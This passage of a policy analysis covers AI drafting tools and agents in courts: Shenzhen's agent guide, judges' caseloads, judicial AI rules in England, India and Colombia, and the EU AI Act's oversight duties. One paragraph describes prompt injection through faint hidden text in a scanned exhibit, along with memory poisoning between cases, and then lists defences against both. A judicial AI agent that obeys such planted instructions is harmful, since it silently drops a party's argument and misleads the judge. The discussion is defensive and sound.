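The right to decline is also weaker against AI that supervisors use, such as software that flags unusual judgments. The High People's Court of Jiangsu, a province in eastern China, has such a platform for criminal sentences. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025), it sends a warning when the gap between the predicted and actual sentences exceeds a fixed threshold.

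Article 5 lets a judge stop using a tool, but here her court is using the tool to monitor her, and Article 5 doesn't let her switch it off. In *被敞视的法官*, an article about judges whose work is constantly visible, Fan argues that digital systems let supervisors follow a judge throughout a case instead of checking her before or after it, and that this adds to the pressure to standardise results.

### Confirming the work of an agent

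Agents make it harder for a judge to confirm what the software has done. A drafting tool gives her one document to check. An agent might search the file, extract dates, calculate interest, look up statutes and draft reasons, with each step building on the one before. If it extracts the wrong date, the result can be wrong even if it does everything else correctly.

In 2026 the Shenzhen court, a local research institute, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong produced a guide to using AI agents in courts, *司法领域智能体技术应用指南*, drafted by Meng Tianyi and Liu Zhuang. AsiaNews reports that it was published on 21 April, but version 1.0 is dated May 2026. The guide offers non-binding advice to judges and developers. Liu, who knows the system unusually well but is not an independent assessor of it, told 第一财经 that wider use of AI in courts carried little risk and great benefit.

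Meng and Liu warn that judges may delegate too much because they misunderstand what an agent can do or because delegating is convenient. For example, a judge may tell the agent to generate a judgment without paying attention to how it established the facts or reasoned about the law. Or she may hand over the evidence and the fact-finding without separating them from clerical work. The steps then form what they call an "automated adjudication chain", and the judge is responsible for a decision she did not make.

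Under the guide, a judge must expressly decide which evidence to accept, what happened, how the law applies and who wins. Developers must prevent agents from offering "ruling suggestions" or "one-click" conclusions, and the system should intercept requests for them. If an agent works through several steps, it must stop at every key decision until a human confirms that decision, and no setting may allow it to skip the confirmation.

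This is stricter than practice elsewhere in China. Courts in Shanghai, Hainan and Guangzhou have introduced software that recommends sentences based on similar cases, and the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice notes that judges may disregard the recommendations. The Shenzhen guide would stop an agent from making them. That protects a judge from anchoring on a recommended sentence before she decides, which a right to disregard the recommendation does not do.

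But the guide does not define confirmation. Developers could show the judge twelve findings and a button to accept them all. Or they could ask her, before showing the agent's answer, whether the borrower has repaid anything and how much. Both designs put a person at the key step, but only the second makes her form her own view, and it better fits the requirement that judges decide expressly. It also takes longer, so a court under pressure to close cases may prefer the first design.

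A judge can't be expected to notice some of the dangers in the guide. A party could hide an instruction in a scanned exhibit, in text too faint for a person to see, telling the agent to leave out the other side's argument. This is called prompt injection. The judge would see a summary that looked normal but omitted that argument. A filing may also cite a statute or case that another AI invented, and the agent may then reason from it. If the agent has long-term memory, false material from one case can affect later ones.

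Meng and Liu therefore recommend safeguards that apply before anything reaches the judge. In principle, courts should extract the relevant information from filings in a structured form and give the agent that instead of the raw filings. They should check the law that parties cite against an official database and clear the agent's memory between cases. An agent may use only approved tools, with the fewest permissions its task needs, and the system should halt automatically when something goes wrong. These precautions are sensible, and they imply that a careful judge is not enough. But extraction creates a new source of error, because it could omit the handwritten receipt from the earlier example.

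The guide also calls for a log of everything an agent does and a record of how the judge reached her decision. These records could show whether judges read the findings they confirm, since a judge who confirms twelve findings in four seconds has not read them. But the records would also let court leaders observe judges even more closely, which is the problem Fan describes. A court could reduce this problem by using the records to redesign the software and keeping them out of judges' individual assessments, but the guide does not require this.

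### The statement of March 2026 and the draft of November

Zhang Jun, the president of the Supreme People's Court, presented the court's annual work report to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, on 9 March 2026. He said that courts would develop AI-assisted trial systems steadily and cautiously, that AI would keep its "assistive" role, and that only judges could bear judicial responsibility. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) presented this as a red line, though Article 5 had already set the same limit in 2022. Zhang's statement is a single sentence in a Supreme People's Court report that otherwise promotes the national platform on which the AI runs. AsiaNews reports that he also praised the Shenzhen programme's "excellent results" that month.

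The work report shows how the assistive principle fits with supervision by court leaders. Zhu and Finder, in *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II*, point out that the passage on court management first discusses yuehe, the leaders' review of draft judgments, and then describes a platform that allows supervision throughout every case. Leaders reviewed 14.163 million cases this way in 2025, when courts concluded 36.2 million, or roughly two in five if both figures count cases the same way. A statement that only judges bear responsibility therefore rules out blaming the AI, but still allows court leaders to review judges' drafts.

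The Supreme People's Court is drafting more detailed rules on how judges use AI. In November 2026 it discussed its draft opinions on regulating AI-assisted adjudication at two meetings with legislators, political advisers, scholars, lawyers and officials from other state bodies. These drafts are separate from the opinions the court issued on 7 September 2026, which deal with lawsuits about AI, such as claims over self-driving cars or copied voices.

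According to the court's account of the meetings, participants agreed that judges must lead and use technology as an aid. They put the quality of judgments first and said that courts must never pursue efficiency alone. They also wanted courts to hold judges responsible for their decisions and court leaders responsible for supervision. They said courts should expand their use of AI only after thorough testing, and never to attract attention or be first. The account describes the participants' consensus but does not quote the draft, so the final wording may be weaker or more specific.

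Some of their suggestions concerned matters the draft had not settled. One official wanted the prohibitions in a chapter of their own. Another proposed an ethics test before a system goes live, monitoring while it runs and an objective evaluation afterwards. These would provide a way to find out whether the software and the judge together reach better decisions, which Article 5 lacks. Another suggestion was to separate generative AI from older systems that analyse large data sets. This makes sense because a judge checks a drafted argument by reading it against the file, but she can assess a predicted sentence only if she knows which cases the prediction was based on. One speaker asked the court to consult more front-line judges, who would know how much time they have for such checks.

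On 23 November, the state-run newspaper Legal Daily still described the opinions as a draft open for comment. They do not appear to have been issued by early December 2026.

If the final opinions keep court leaders in charge of supervision, leaders will increasingly read reasons that a model wrote. Until now, a division head could sometimes tell from a muddled draft that the judge had not thought the case through. That will no longer work with a language model, which can write equally clear reasons for a careful decision and a hasty one. Leaders would then have to open the case file more often, although yuehe is appealing because they can usually read just the draft.

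### Less than three hours per case

The participants' warning about efficiency matters because efficiency is the main benefit Shenzhen claims for its system. AsiaNews, citing official data, reports that the average judge there handled 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than in 2024. The national average in 2024 was 354. Shenzhen's judges also handled 261 more cases each than the average for their province, Guangdong.

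If a judge works 2,000 hours a year, or eight hours a day for 250 days, the figures leave her this much time for each case:

| Judges | Cases per judge | Hours per case |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2024 | 354 | 5.6 |
| Guangdong average used for comparison | 483 | 4.1 |
| Shenzhen, 2024 | 495 | 4.0 |
| Shenzhen, 2025 | 744 | 2.7 |

*Calculated from AsiaNews's figures, assuming 2,000 working hours a year for every judge.*

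The 2.7 hours must cover reading the file, holding any hearing, deciding, checking the AI's output and finishing the judgment, as well as meetings and training. The actual time per case may be higher, since many judges presumably work overtime and assistants do some of the work. But overtime alone is unlikely to explain the change. To give 744 cases the same four hours each as in 2024, a judge would have to work about 3,000 hours, or twelve hours a day.

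Faster drafting may account for only part of the fall from 4.0 hours to 2.7. Courts in Hainan, another southern province, say that their AI cut the time for writing a judgment by 70%, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. If Shenzhen's system did as well in every case, it would save the full 1.35 hours only if writing had taken about 1.9 of the original 4.0. Writing could take that long in a case with long reasons, but in a simple loan case the judge would have to save time elsewhere too, perhaps by reading less of the file.

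At this pace, a judge who spends ten more minutes checking each AI summary needs an extra 124 hours a year, in which she would otherwise finish about 46 cases. Article 5 lets her decline to use the AI and write every judgment herself, but she will fall behind if her colleagues use it and her court compares how many cases each judge closes. A court vice-president raised a similar concern with Liu, that judges who are good with AI would speed up and the others might look less efficient.

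However, we can't conclude that the AI caused judges to handle 249 more cases each. The system went live in the middle of 2024, so judges already had it for half of the baseline year. The number of judges may also have changed. Courts across China concluded 8.9% more cases in 2025, and the same growth in Shenzhen would have raised the average from 495 to about 539. The AI is only one possible explanation for the remaining 205 or so cases.

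A change in how courts count cases may also explain the increase. Before 2025, courts often tried mediation first and registered a case only if mediation failed. Since then, they have registered the dispute first and then sent it to mediation. The Supreme People's Court removed disputes settled by early mediation from both years' figures before it calculated national growth. If Shenzhen did not, part of its increase consists of disputes that mediators settled and the court would not have counted a year earlier.

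The mix of cases also affects how many a judge can close. Nationally, 29% of the cases that courts concluded in 2025 were enforcement cases, in which a court makes someone comply with an existing decision and usually writes no new judgment on who was right. Loan disputes were the largest group of civil cases at first instance, with 4.79 million concluded, 14% more than in 2024. If Shenzhen's courts received many more of these, the average judge could close more cases without working faster on any type. Small-loan judges were also the ones who saw little use for the AI, so it would account for little of that increase.

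The caseload figures also don't show whether judgments got better or worse, and neither AsiaNews nor 第一财经 gives an error rate for the Shenzhen courts or says how many of their judgments higher courts reversed. If, for illustration, 5% of judgments were wrong in both years, the average judge would have made about 25 wrong decisions in 2024 and 37 in 2025. To keep the number at 25, she would have had to reduce her error rate to 3.3% while spending a third less time on each case.

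The national figures are encouraging but are weak evidence of AI's effect. The Supreme People's Court reports that the appeal rate fell by 2.4 percentage points in 2025, and the rate of complaints and applications for retrial by 0.6 points. It takes this as evidence that more disputes end at the first judgment because the public is more satisfied with the courts. But most of those judgments came from courts outside the Shenzhen trial, and a litigant may accept a wrong judgment because an appeal costs too much. Courts and judges are also assessed partly on appeal rates, so they have reason to discourage appeals as well as to judge well.

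Corrections are too rare to be much use in estimating the overall error rate. In 2025 courts heard 8,728 cases in which prosecutors formally challenged a judgment, and changed the result in 3,992 of them, or nearly half. Prosecutors choose which judgments to challenge, so this share is not representative of all judgments, and the number of changed results is tiny compared with the 36.2 million cases that courts concluded. If an AI summary left out a receipt for 30,000 yuan, the error would seldom appear in these statistics.

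The work report finds lower rates of appeal and retrial applications in regions that have used the national platform for more than six months, including Zhejiang, Sichuan and Henan, than in the country as a whole. But these regions may have had lower rates before they joined, and the platform also handles filing, case management and supervision, so the comparison doesn't show that AI drafting caused the difference.

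The trial in 23 courts offers a better opportunity because other courts will receive the system later and can serve as a comparison in the meantime. The Supreme People's Court could take one type of dispute, such as contested company cases, and compare reversal rates in both groups before and after the trial courts began using the AI. Since appeals miss many errors, it could also have experienced judges reread a random sample of files from each group without telling them which judgments were drafted with the AI.

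## Rules for judges in England, India and Colombia

Judges in Shenzhen may have a language model write the reasons for a decision they have already made, but the Indian state of Gujarat prohibits this, even if the judge checks the reasons carefully afterwards. Judges in England and Wales may use AI output once they have reviewed, verified and approved it. In Colombia, the Constitutional Court upheld a judgment that contained answers from ChatGPT because the judge had done the reasoning himself. The Philippines and the Australian state of Victoria also produced rules or guidelines for judges in 2026.

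### England: approving every output

The senior judges of England and Wales first issued guidance on AI in December 2023. The current version, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), dates from October 2025 and replaced one that was six months old. According to the accompanying announcement, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), the guidance applies to clerks, judicial assistants, legal advisers and other support staff as well as judges. Covering support staff matters because a judge may rely on a research note without knowing that her assistant wrote it with AI.

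In October 2026 the judiciary added a position statement. It requires judges to review, verify and approve every AI output, and it limits what they may use AI for. Legal Cheek reports that the tools must not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, analysis or discretion. *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, lists the reason as the first of five principles, which is that judges must protect the integrity of the administration of justice and uphold the rule of law. The statement and the guidance both stress that judges are personally responsible for whatever appears in their name.

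"Review", "approve" and "verify" probably mean different things. A judge reviews a summary by reading it and approves it by accepting responsibility for it, which might take a minute. To verify it, she has to compare it with something else, such as the file. How much work that takes depends on whether she thinks she must read the whole file or only make a few spot checks.

The judiciary also supervises the AI tools. Birss considers new products, uses and pilots within a central steering group, and all oversight of how tools are developed, tested and introduced goes through that group. Anyone with concerns about a tool can raise them there. The pilots have covered transcription, document analysis and the administrative work of senior judges, and the judiciary used their results in preparing the statement. Legal Cheek does not report error rates for the pilots.

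A central group could notice problems that no single judge would. If a tool omits something important from 3% of its summaries, a judge who uses it 50 times a year will get one or two such summaries and may not notice the omissions. A group that collects reports from hundreds of judges could see the pattern, but only if the judges notice and report the errors.

In some of the uses that Birss recommends, the judge writes the judgment, AI checks it, and the judge can ignore bad suggestions. In *Judging AI*, Rozenberg reports a lecture in which Birss described a judge who had clarified the wording of draft judgments after consulting AI, though the judge did not always agree with it. Other judges, after drafting a judgment that must not identify the people in it, ask AI to suggest redactions. AI has picked up details that look harmless separately but together reveal someone's identity.

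### Gujarat: a ban that review cannot lift

The Gujarat High Court released its policy on 4 April 2026. It covers all judicial officers in the state and court staff, according to Prasad (2026), in *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making*. The text, which the Indian legal and tax site TaxGuru reproduces, forbids using AI to write or substantially compose a judgment, "even if subsequently reviewed by a judge". It also forbids using AI to sort evidence, summarise testimony or assess witnesses' credibility.

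The High Court's reasons for the ban include hidden bias and invented cases, but also gradual over-reliance on AI, "less use of human mind" and a loss of public trust. It holds that weighing evidence and applying the law belong exclusively to human beings, who answer to their conscience. Better review would not meet this objection, because even if a judge caught every mistake in an AI draft, AI would still have been used for work that the High Court reserves for the judge.

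The ban also has a practical justification. Green found that people in other settings tend to accept machine output despite instructions to verify it. If judges do the same, a rule that relies on checking will sometimes fail. The limits on evidence also address the weakness in Shenzhen's method. A Gujarat judge may not have AI organise the evidence, so she could not overlook the borrower's handwritten receipt because an AI summary had omitted it. For other documents, she must read the original before she acts on a summary. These rules are safer, but they save her almost no reading time.

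Judges in Gujarat may still use AI for legal research, translation, transcription and checking grammar if someone verifies the results. They may also use it to improve the language and structure of a draft judgment if the legal analysis and reasoning remain entirely their own. They may ask it for an outline of a judgment, which they must then review and rewrite.

The policy does not make clear exactly which uses of AI it permits. It allows an outline but bans any use of AI in "judgment preparation". It allows help with interpreting statutes but bans help with applying the law. The bans apply despite anything else in the policy, so they should override the permissions, which would leave some of those with little effect. Another clause lets people present AI text as their own in a court document, defined to include judgments, after they have substantially reviewed and edited it. Because any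 breach counts as misconduct, a cautious judge would probably not ask AI for an outline.

Other Indian courts have different rules. Kerala's High Court adopted the country's first such policy in July 2025. The chief justice of the Punjab and Haryana High Court had judges told not to use ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or similar tools for writing judgments or for legal research, News Arena India reports. Judges there could therefore face action for using AI to do legal research that Gujarat permits.

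### India's national draft

On 3 June 2026 India's Supreme Court published draft regulations for every court and tribunal in the country, which may replace this patchwork with a common set of rules. Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* reports that a committee headed by Justice P.S. Narasimha prepared the draft. It followed a case in which a trial court relied on precedents that AI had invented, one of the problems Chambers and Partners describe in their account of the draft.

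The Supreme Court of India extended the deadline for public comment on its draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) from 20 June to 15 July after people asked for more time. If the regulations are adopted, the chief justice of each High Court would choose the date they take effect in that court and the courts below it. Gujarat's policy remains in force until its High Court revises it, subject to any directions from the Supreme Court.

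The draft's presumption is the opposite of Gujarat's. Courts should actively look for AI tools that reduce delay or improve access to justice, and anyone who restricts a tool must give written reasons. One regulation is titled "Innovation over Restraint". The Supreme Court's committee justifies its limits on AI by human primacy. AI may only assist, and judges alone have authority over the facts, the law and the result.

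Under the draft, officers must take reasonable care to verify AI output before using it, but they may skip this step if they record their reasons. The draft doesn't specify which reasons are acceptable, so an officer could presumably cite lack of time. She would remain solely accountable for her decision even if nobody had checked the output, and could not blame an invented citation on the software. The English statement requires judges to verify every output and contains no such exemption.

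No court may reach a judgment or a finding of fact based solely on AI output, and AI may not take part in sentencing or deciding a case without human review. Courts may not use AI to monitor judges continuously unless a law specifically authorises it, so a platform that tracks a judge's every click, as some in China do, would need a statute.

Having AI draft a judgment for a judge to review is neither on the list of prohibited uses nor among the permitted examples. A court could use AI this way only with prior written approval from the body that oversees its AI. High Courts may add their own directions if these are consistent with the national standards. A restriction must also go no further than the concern behind it requires, so it is unclear whether Gujarat's stricter ban would survive.

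### The Colombian judge who had already decided

Colombia's leading authority comes from a case about a boy with autism. His mother, who lived in extreme poverty, asked his health insurer to waive the charges for his therapy and pay for transport to it. When the insurer did not waive them, she brought a tutela, a fast procedure for protecting fundamental rights. A judge ruled for her in December 2022, and the insurer appealed.

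The appeal judge upheld the ruling on 30 January 2023. His judgment set out his conclusion, the relevant articles of the constitution and a 2016 precedent with very similar facts, and then explained why the charges were a barrier to treatment. He announced only after this explanation that he would use AI to extend his arguments. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 four questions, including whether autistic children were exempt from the charges and whether courts should grant a tutela in such cases, and copied the answers into the judgment.

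In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, Colombia's Constitutional Court (Corte Constitucional, 2024) held that the judgment was valid because the judge himself had established the facts, applied the law, given reasons and reached the decision before he consulted ChatGPT. The court considered whether the family had lost the guarantee of a natural judge, which is the right to have one's case decided by the judge designated by law. It concluded that ChatGPT had not replaced the judge.

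The court's evidence for this sequence was the layout of the judgment and the judge's sworn statement, both of which came from the judge himself. A judge who consulted ChatGPT first could produce the same layout by writing a conventional judgment and putting the AI's answers at the end. There is no reason to think this judge did so, but a draft dated before the consultation would be better evidence. Experiments with experts also suggest that deciding first only partly protects against the AI's influence.

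The Corte Constitucional held that using AI in place of a judge's own reasoning about facts, evidence and law would violate the right to a natural judge. The court did not have to rule on a judge who asks the AI first, but its holding would cover one who simply adopted ChatGPT's answer. It is less clear whether it would cover a judge who asked ChatGPT, thought the case through and agreed with it.

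The court still found that the judge had misused the tool. ChatGPT had wrongly attributed the exemption to Law 1753 of 2015; the child was entitled to it under other provisions. The judge disclosed the AI's answers, accepted responsibility for them and said he had corroborated the information, but he included the error in his judgment.

The Corte Constitucional also considered his disclosure incomplete. The chambers of one of its judges tried ChatGPT in March 2024 and found that the answers varied depending on whether the user claimed to be a judge or a student, or gave no background. The parties therefore need more information than a transcript of questions and answers.

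The court laid down twelve principles, including transparency, privacy, verification and human control. In practice, a judge who uses AI must:

- tell the parties that she used it, and show which parts of the decision contain its output;
- explain how the tool works, what its limits are, why she needed it and how she learned to use it;
- check that the information is real, suits the case and respects the facts and the law;
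- keep personal data out of tools that might leak it;
- avoid asking a general-purpose model how to resolve the case.

Under this last standard, the judge should not have asked ChatGPT whether courts should grant such claims, even after deciding the case. A judge may ask what autism is or which sources to consult, but must treat the answers as risky.

Two further duties are hard to apply. Judges should avoid "black box" systems, whose path from input to output is unknown, and should make sure that a tool's training data are recent and relevant to Colombia. Taken literally, these duties would rule out ChatGPT, since a judge can neither follow its calculations nor inspect its training data. The Corte Constitucional called a ban on AI in the courts naive, so it presumably did not intend that result.

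The court worried that judges might end up with more work, because they would have to check the AI's information as well as look it up. It still extended its ruling beyond the parties and told the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, which runs the judiciary, to issue guidelines within four months. The Consejo (2024) later sent the judgment and a plain-language explanation of it to all judicial staff.

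### Who would notice a breach

The Colombian case reached the Constitutional Court because the judge disclosed in his judgment that he had used ChatGPT. The court first passed over the case, and took it only after two of its own judges and the national ombudsman asked it to reconsider, all citing the use of AI. Without that disclosure, a careful reader might have noticed the wrong statute but would have had no particular reason to suspect that AI was involved.

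Colombia's disclosure duty is meant to let the parties challenge improper AI use. A litigant who learns of it can ask the same judge to annul the affected proceedings, raise the point on appeal, or bring a tutela against the judgment. The Corte Constitucional criticised the first judge who admitted using ChatGPT, but praised his innovative and honest conduct and did not punish him. That seems sensible where disclosure is almost the only way to discover AI use, because punishing him would have discouraged other judges from admitting it.

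Gujarat's policy may encourage judges to hide prohibited uses of AI. A breach can lead to disciplinary proceedings, and to civil or criminal liability under other laws. Assistants must tell the judge when they have used AI, and officers must record its use in research notes and similar papers, so a judge has some chance of catching a breach by her staff. But nobody has to tell the parties. If a judge has a chatbot write her reasons at home and checks the citations, she leaves little evidence of the breach, and the possible penalties give her a strong reason not to disclose it.

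India's draft regulations would create many more ways to find errors. Courts would declare their own use of AI on a standard form and tell the parties when it materially helps with managing the case or analysing documents. They would keep a register of approved tools and audit each one at least once a year. Officers who supervise a tool would have to immediately report errors with possible legal consequences, and High Courts would share what they learned. A party harmed by a prohibited use could apply to the court where the use occurred, although this may mean asking the judge who made the mistake to rule on it. A committee of judges could then suspend the tool or order other remedies.

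In England, a judge reviews, verifies and approves AI output in private. The losing party can discover an invented citation by looking the case up, but the judgment will not show whether the judge read only a summary or approved the output after thirty seconds. A litigant who suspects this would presumably have to appeal or complain about the judge's conduct. Birss's steering group can act on reports about a faulty tool, but holding judges fully accountable has little practical effect if nobody knows when they skip the check.

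### Polishing a finished draft

All these rules allow, or could allow, judges to get some help with language, because polishing seems less dangerous than drafting. Suppose a landlord sues to evict a tenant and testifies that he posted a notice to quit. The tenant denies receiving it, and there is no other evidence. The judge dismisses the claim and writes, "The landlord has not proved that he gave notice." She asks a model to make the finished draft more concise, and it changes the sentence to "The landlord did not give notice."

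The new sentence is shorter and the landlord still loses, but the reason for the decision has changed. The judge thought the evidence was too weak to show that the landlord had sent the notice. The polished judgment finds that he did not send it, which suggests that he lied in court. The landlord may now have a good ground of appeal against a decision that was originally sound.

A tool that rarely makes such changes can seem reliable and still damage many judgments. As a hypothetical example, if a model altered the meaning of one sentence in 2,000, and a judgment had 150 sentences, about 7% of polished judgments would contain at least one altered sentence. A judge who polished 200 judgments a year would sign about 14 of them. Polishing also can't compensate by correcting wrong decisions, since the judge has asked only for better prose.

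| Rules | May the judge polish her draft with AI? | If she signs the altered sentence |
|---|---|---|
| England | Yes, if she reviews, verifies and approves the result | She is accountable for it as if she had written it |
| Gujarat | Yes, with an approved private tool, if the reasoning stays entirely hers | She has probably committed misconduct |
| India's national draft | Only with prior written approval | The court may have to report it and hear an application from the landlord |
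| Colombia | Yes, if she discloses the use and verifies the text | A party can challenge the judgment |

An English judge could follow the required steps and still breach the statement. She might compare the polished text with her draft, miss a sentence in which the AI had displaced her reasoning, and approve the text in good faith. On a lenient reading, she would have met the duty to check, but the statement forbids AI from displacing a judge's reasoning.

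In Gujarat, the judge may not enter party names, details of a pending case or unpublished court documents into a public chatbot, so pasting her draft into the free version of ChatGPT is a breach even if the model changes nothing. If she uses an approved private tool, polishing is lawful only if the reasoning remains entirely hers. The altered sentence breaks that condition and probably also the ban on letting AI substantially influence a finding of fact. The policy makes any violation misconduct and doesn't require intent. A disciplinary body would surely treat one missed sentence more leniently than a judgment written by AI, but TaxGuru's text contains no scale of penalties.

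Whether the Supreme Court of India's draft prohibits the finding that the landlord sent no notice depends on whether anyone "reached" it. No human did, so it arguably rests solely on AI output and is absolutely prohibited. The landlord could then apply to the court for a remedy. If the court had declared that it used AI, he would know to look for a problem, but he would still need the judge's original draft to prove where the finding came from.

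The example is hardest for the Colombian approach, which relies on when the judge decided. The judge in the example decided before she used the model, but the model then replaced one of her reasons. In the ChatGPT case, the AI's answers came after the judge's own reasons, and his judgment would have been complete without the answers. Under the Corte Constitucional's own logic, a court should therefore also ask whether the reasoning in the final text is the judge's own. The duty to show which parts contain AI output would help only if she kept her first draft, since the model may have changed every paragraph.

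Software that compares two versions of a document can show a judge every word the model changed. If the model has altered 40 sentences and she spends 15 seconds on each, the check takes ten minutes, or about 33 hours a year for 200 judgments. An easier method is to have the model list its suggestions without changing the draft. She then makes each change herself, much as the judge in Rozenberg's account clarified wording after consulting AI, and any suggestion she overlooks has no effect on the judgment. Neither Gujarat's policy nor the Colombian judgment distinguishes between these two ways of polishing a draft, although the second removes most of the danger.

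## The European Union's AI Act and human oversight in courts

The English, Indian and Colombian rules mainly bind judges and their staff. The European Union's AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024, also binds the software's developers. Its approach comes from product safety law. A provider, who develops a system, must make it fit for use, and a deployer, who uses it at work, must use it properly. A court that buys a drafting tool is a deployer, and one that builds its own, as Shenzhen's did with a private company, would probably be a provider as well.

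### How the Act reaches courts

The Act's main duties apply only to high-risk systems, and its Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Point 8(a) covers AI meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to the facts of a case. Recital 61 cites the risks of bias, error and opacity as the reason. It adds that AI may support judges but not replace them, because "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (Gültekin-Várkonyi, 2025) points out that a recital explains a law's purpose but is not binding by itself. The binding oversight duties are in Articles 14 and 26.

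The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret point 8(a) broadly. A tool is covered if it helps a court either research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, so a tool that interprets precedents is covered even if it never applies them. A court-appointed expert may be acting on the court's behalf, and if so, the expert's software is also covered. Software that a party's lawyer uses is not covered, even though the judge will read its output.

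The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk category just by requiring a person to review its output. If that were enough, nearly every court tool would fall outside the category, since a judge normally has to sign the judgment anyway.

However, whether a system is high-risk depends on what the provider intends it for. A public chatbot does not become high-risk merely because a judge asks it about a pending case, as the Colombian judge did. Article 25 narrows this gap by treating a deployer as the provider if the deployer changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. That might apply to a court that officially adopts a general chatbot to draft judgments, but it is less clear that it would apply to one judge typing a question.

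### An anonymiser and a drafting tool

Some tools fall within Annex III but have little influence on the result. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt such a tool if it meets at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review;
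- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system cannot be exempted if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or likely behaviour. A listed tool that predicts from a defendant's record whether he will reoffend is therefore always high-risk.

Software that removes names and addresses from judgments before publication doesn't need the exemption. Recital 61 treats anonymisation as administrative work that does not affect the administration of justice in individual cases, so the software falls outside point 8(a). If it misses a name, it may harm a family's privacy, but it doesn't change the judge's decision.

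A tool that reads the parties' submissions, finds the law and drafts reasons clearly falls within point 8(a). The European Commission does not treat a tool as preparatory if it evaluates the case or recommends a result, whether or not a judge will revise the text. Draft reasons are therefore not preparatory, because they assess the case itself, though a list of relevant statutes can be. The Commission applies this rule even to software that fills in templates for small claims, or for payment orders where nobody disputes the debt.

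Shenzhen's method is a harder case, because the judge chooses the result before the model writes the reasons. A provider's argument that the model improves a completed human activity could be made but would probably fail, because a judge who has chosen a result but written no reasons has not completed the judgment. Shenzhen's system also summarises the facts beforehand, and the Commission assesses connected functions together.

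The exemption matters most for tools that do less than this. The AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a public guide, gives several examples:

| What the tool does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts new claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | No | The task is procedural or preparatory |
| Sorts claims and recommends which are admissible | Yes | It assesses substance, even if staff review the recommendation |
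| Groups similar claims by their facts | Probably not | The task is preparatory |
| Groups claims, finds similar decisions and proposes text for the judgment | Yes | The combined output may influence the result |
| Improves the style of a finished judgment | No | The judge has already done the work |
| Compares a finished draft with the file and lists facts it does not address | No | It checks the draft without suggesting answers |

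A supplier that adds one function to an exempt tool can therefore bring the whole product under the Act.

The style editor is exempt only if its provider intends it to leave the content unchanged. An editor sold purely for polishing would therefore presumably stay exempt even if it occasionally changed "has not proved that he gave notice" to "did not give notice", and Article 14 would not require its provider to help the judge catch the change.

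The treatment of evidence is also questionable. The European Commission places a tool that reconstructs a timeline from the evidence outside point 8(a), because it organises material without evaluating it, while software that summarises the key arguments in a hearing transcript may be high-risk. Yet a timeline can omit a borrower's cash repayment as easily as a summary can. The danger to the borrower depends more on whether the judge reads the timeline instead of the file than on whether the software evaluates the evidence.

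Some Chinese courts use software that flags unusual judgments, which could qualify as a detector of departures from past decisions. But the judge must have finished her assessment first, and someone must then review the case meaningfully instead of just accepting the flag. The software also must not derive criteria from past cases and propose a new assessment. A platform that predicts the proper sentence and warns the judge when hers differs would probably fail this last condition. If it also rated the judges, it might be profiling them.

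Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that providers decide for themselves whether their tools are exempt, and that no authority checks this before launch. They also point out that people may rely too heavily on a tool meant only to support a decision. Article 14's safeguards against such overreliance no longer apply once the provider has exempted the tool.

The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. Lawyers were still calling them a draft in November, so they could change.

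### What the provider must build in

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the software, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The person in charge of oversight must be able to:

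- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

The provider of a drafting tool might tell the court that the tool handles loan contracts well but often misses counterclaims. The tool might link each finding of fact to a page in the file, so that the judge can see whether the evidence supports it. She must at least be able to delete a paragraph and write her own if she is to override the draft. A stop button matters less for this tool, which stops once it has written the draft, than for an agent that works through hundreds of files and can repeat a mistake many times before anyone looks.

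These requirements mostly concern what the overseer must be able to do. Article 14 does not expressly require a judge to read the file or form her own view before seeing the draft. A provider could supply page links, clear instructions and an easy way to override, and a judge could still sign every draft unread. Whether the provider would then have complied depends on what "effectively" means, which is the main point on which Laux and Ruschemeier dispute a lenient reading.

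### What the court must do

Article 26 sets out the court's duties as deployer. The court must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the data that go into the system, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. If the system appears to pose a risk, the court must stop using it and report the problem. The court must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Litigants in EU courts should therefore learn that AI was involved, whereas Gujarat does not require anyone to tell them.

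A judge has the authority to reject a draft. A junior clerk who checks drafts for her may lack that authority, in which case naming the clerk as overseer would not satisfy Article 26. The support that Article 26 requires is harder to define. Training alone would not help a judge who had a caseload like Shenzhen's, but the article sets no maximum caseload and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

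Laux and Ruschemeier list workload among the causes of automation bias identified in the psychological literature, along with tiredness, complex tasks, poor interfaces and weak accountability. The provider controls the interface, but the court controls most of the other causes. Yet automation bias appears in the Act only among the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the two articles should be read together, so that a deployer must also make its overseers aware of the bias, as far as it controls the causes. This reading is plausible because a provider cannot reduce a judge's caseload, but the text doesn't clearly require it.

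### Awareness without a test

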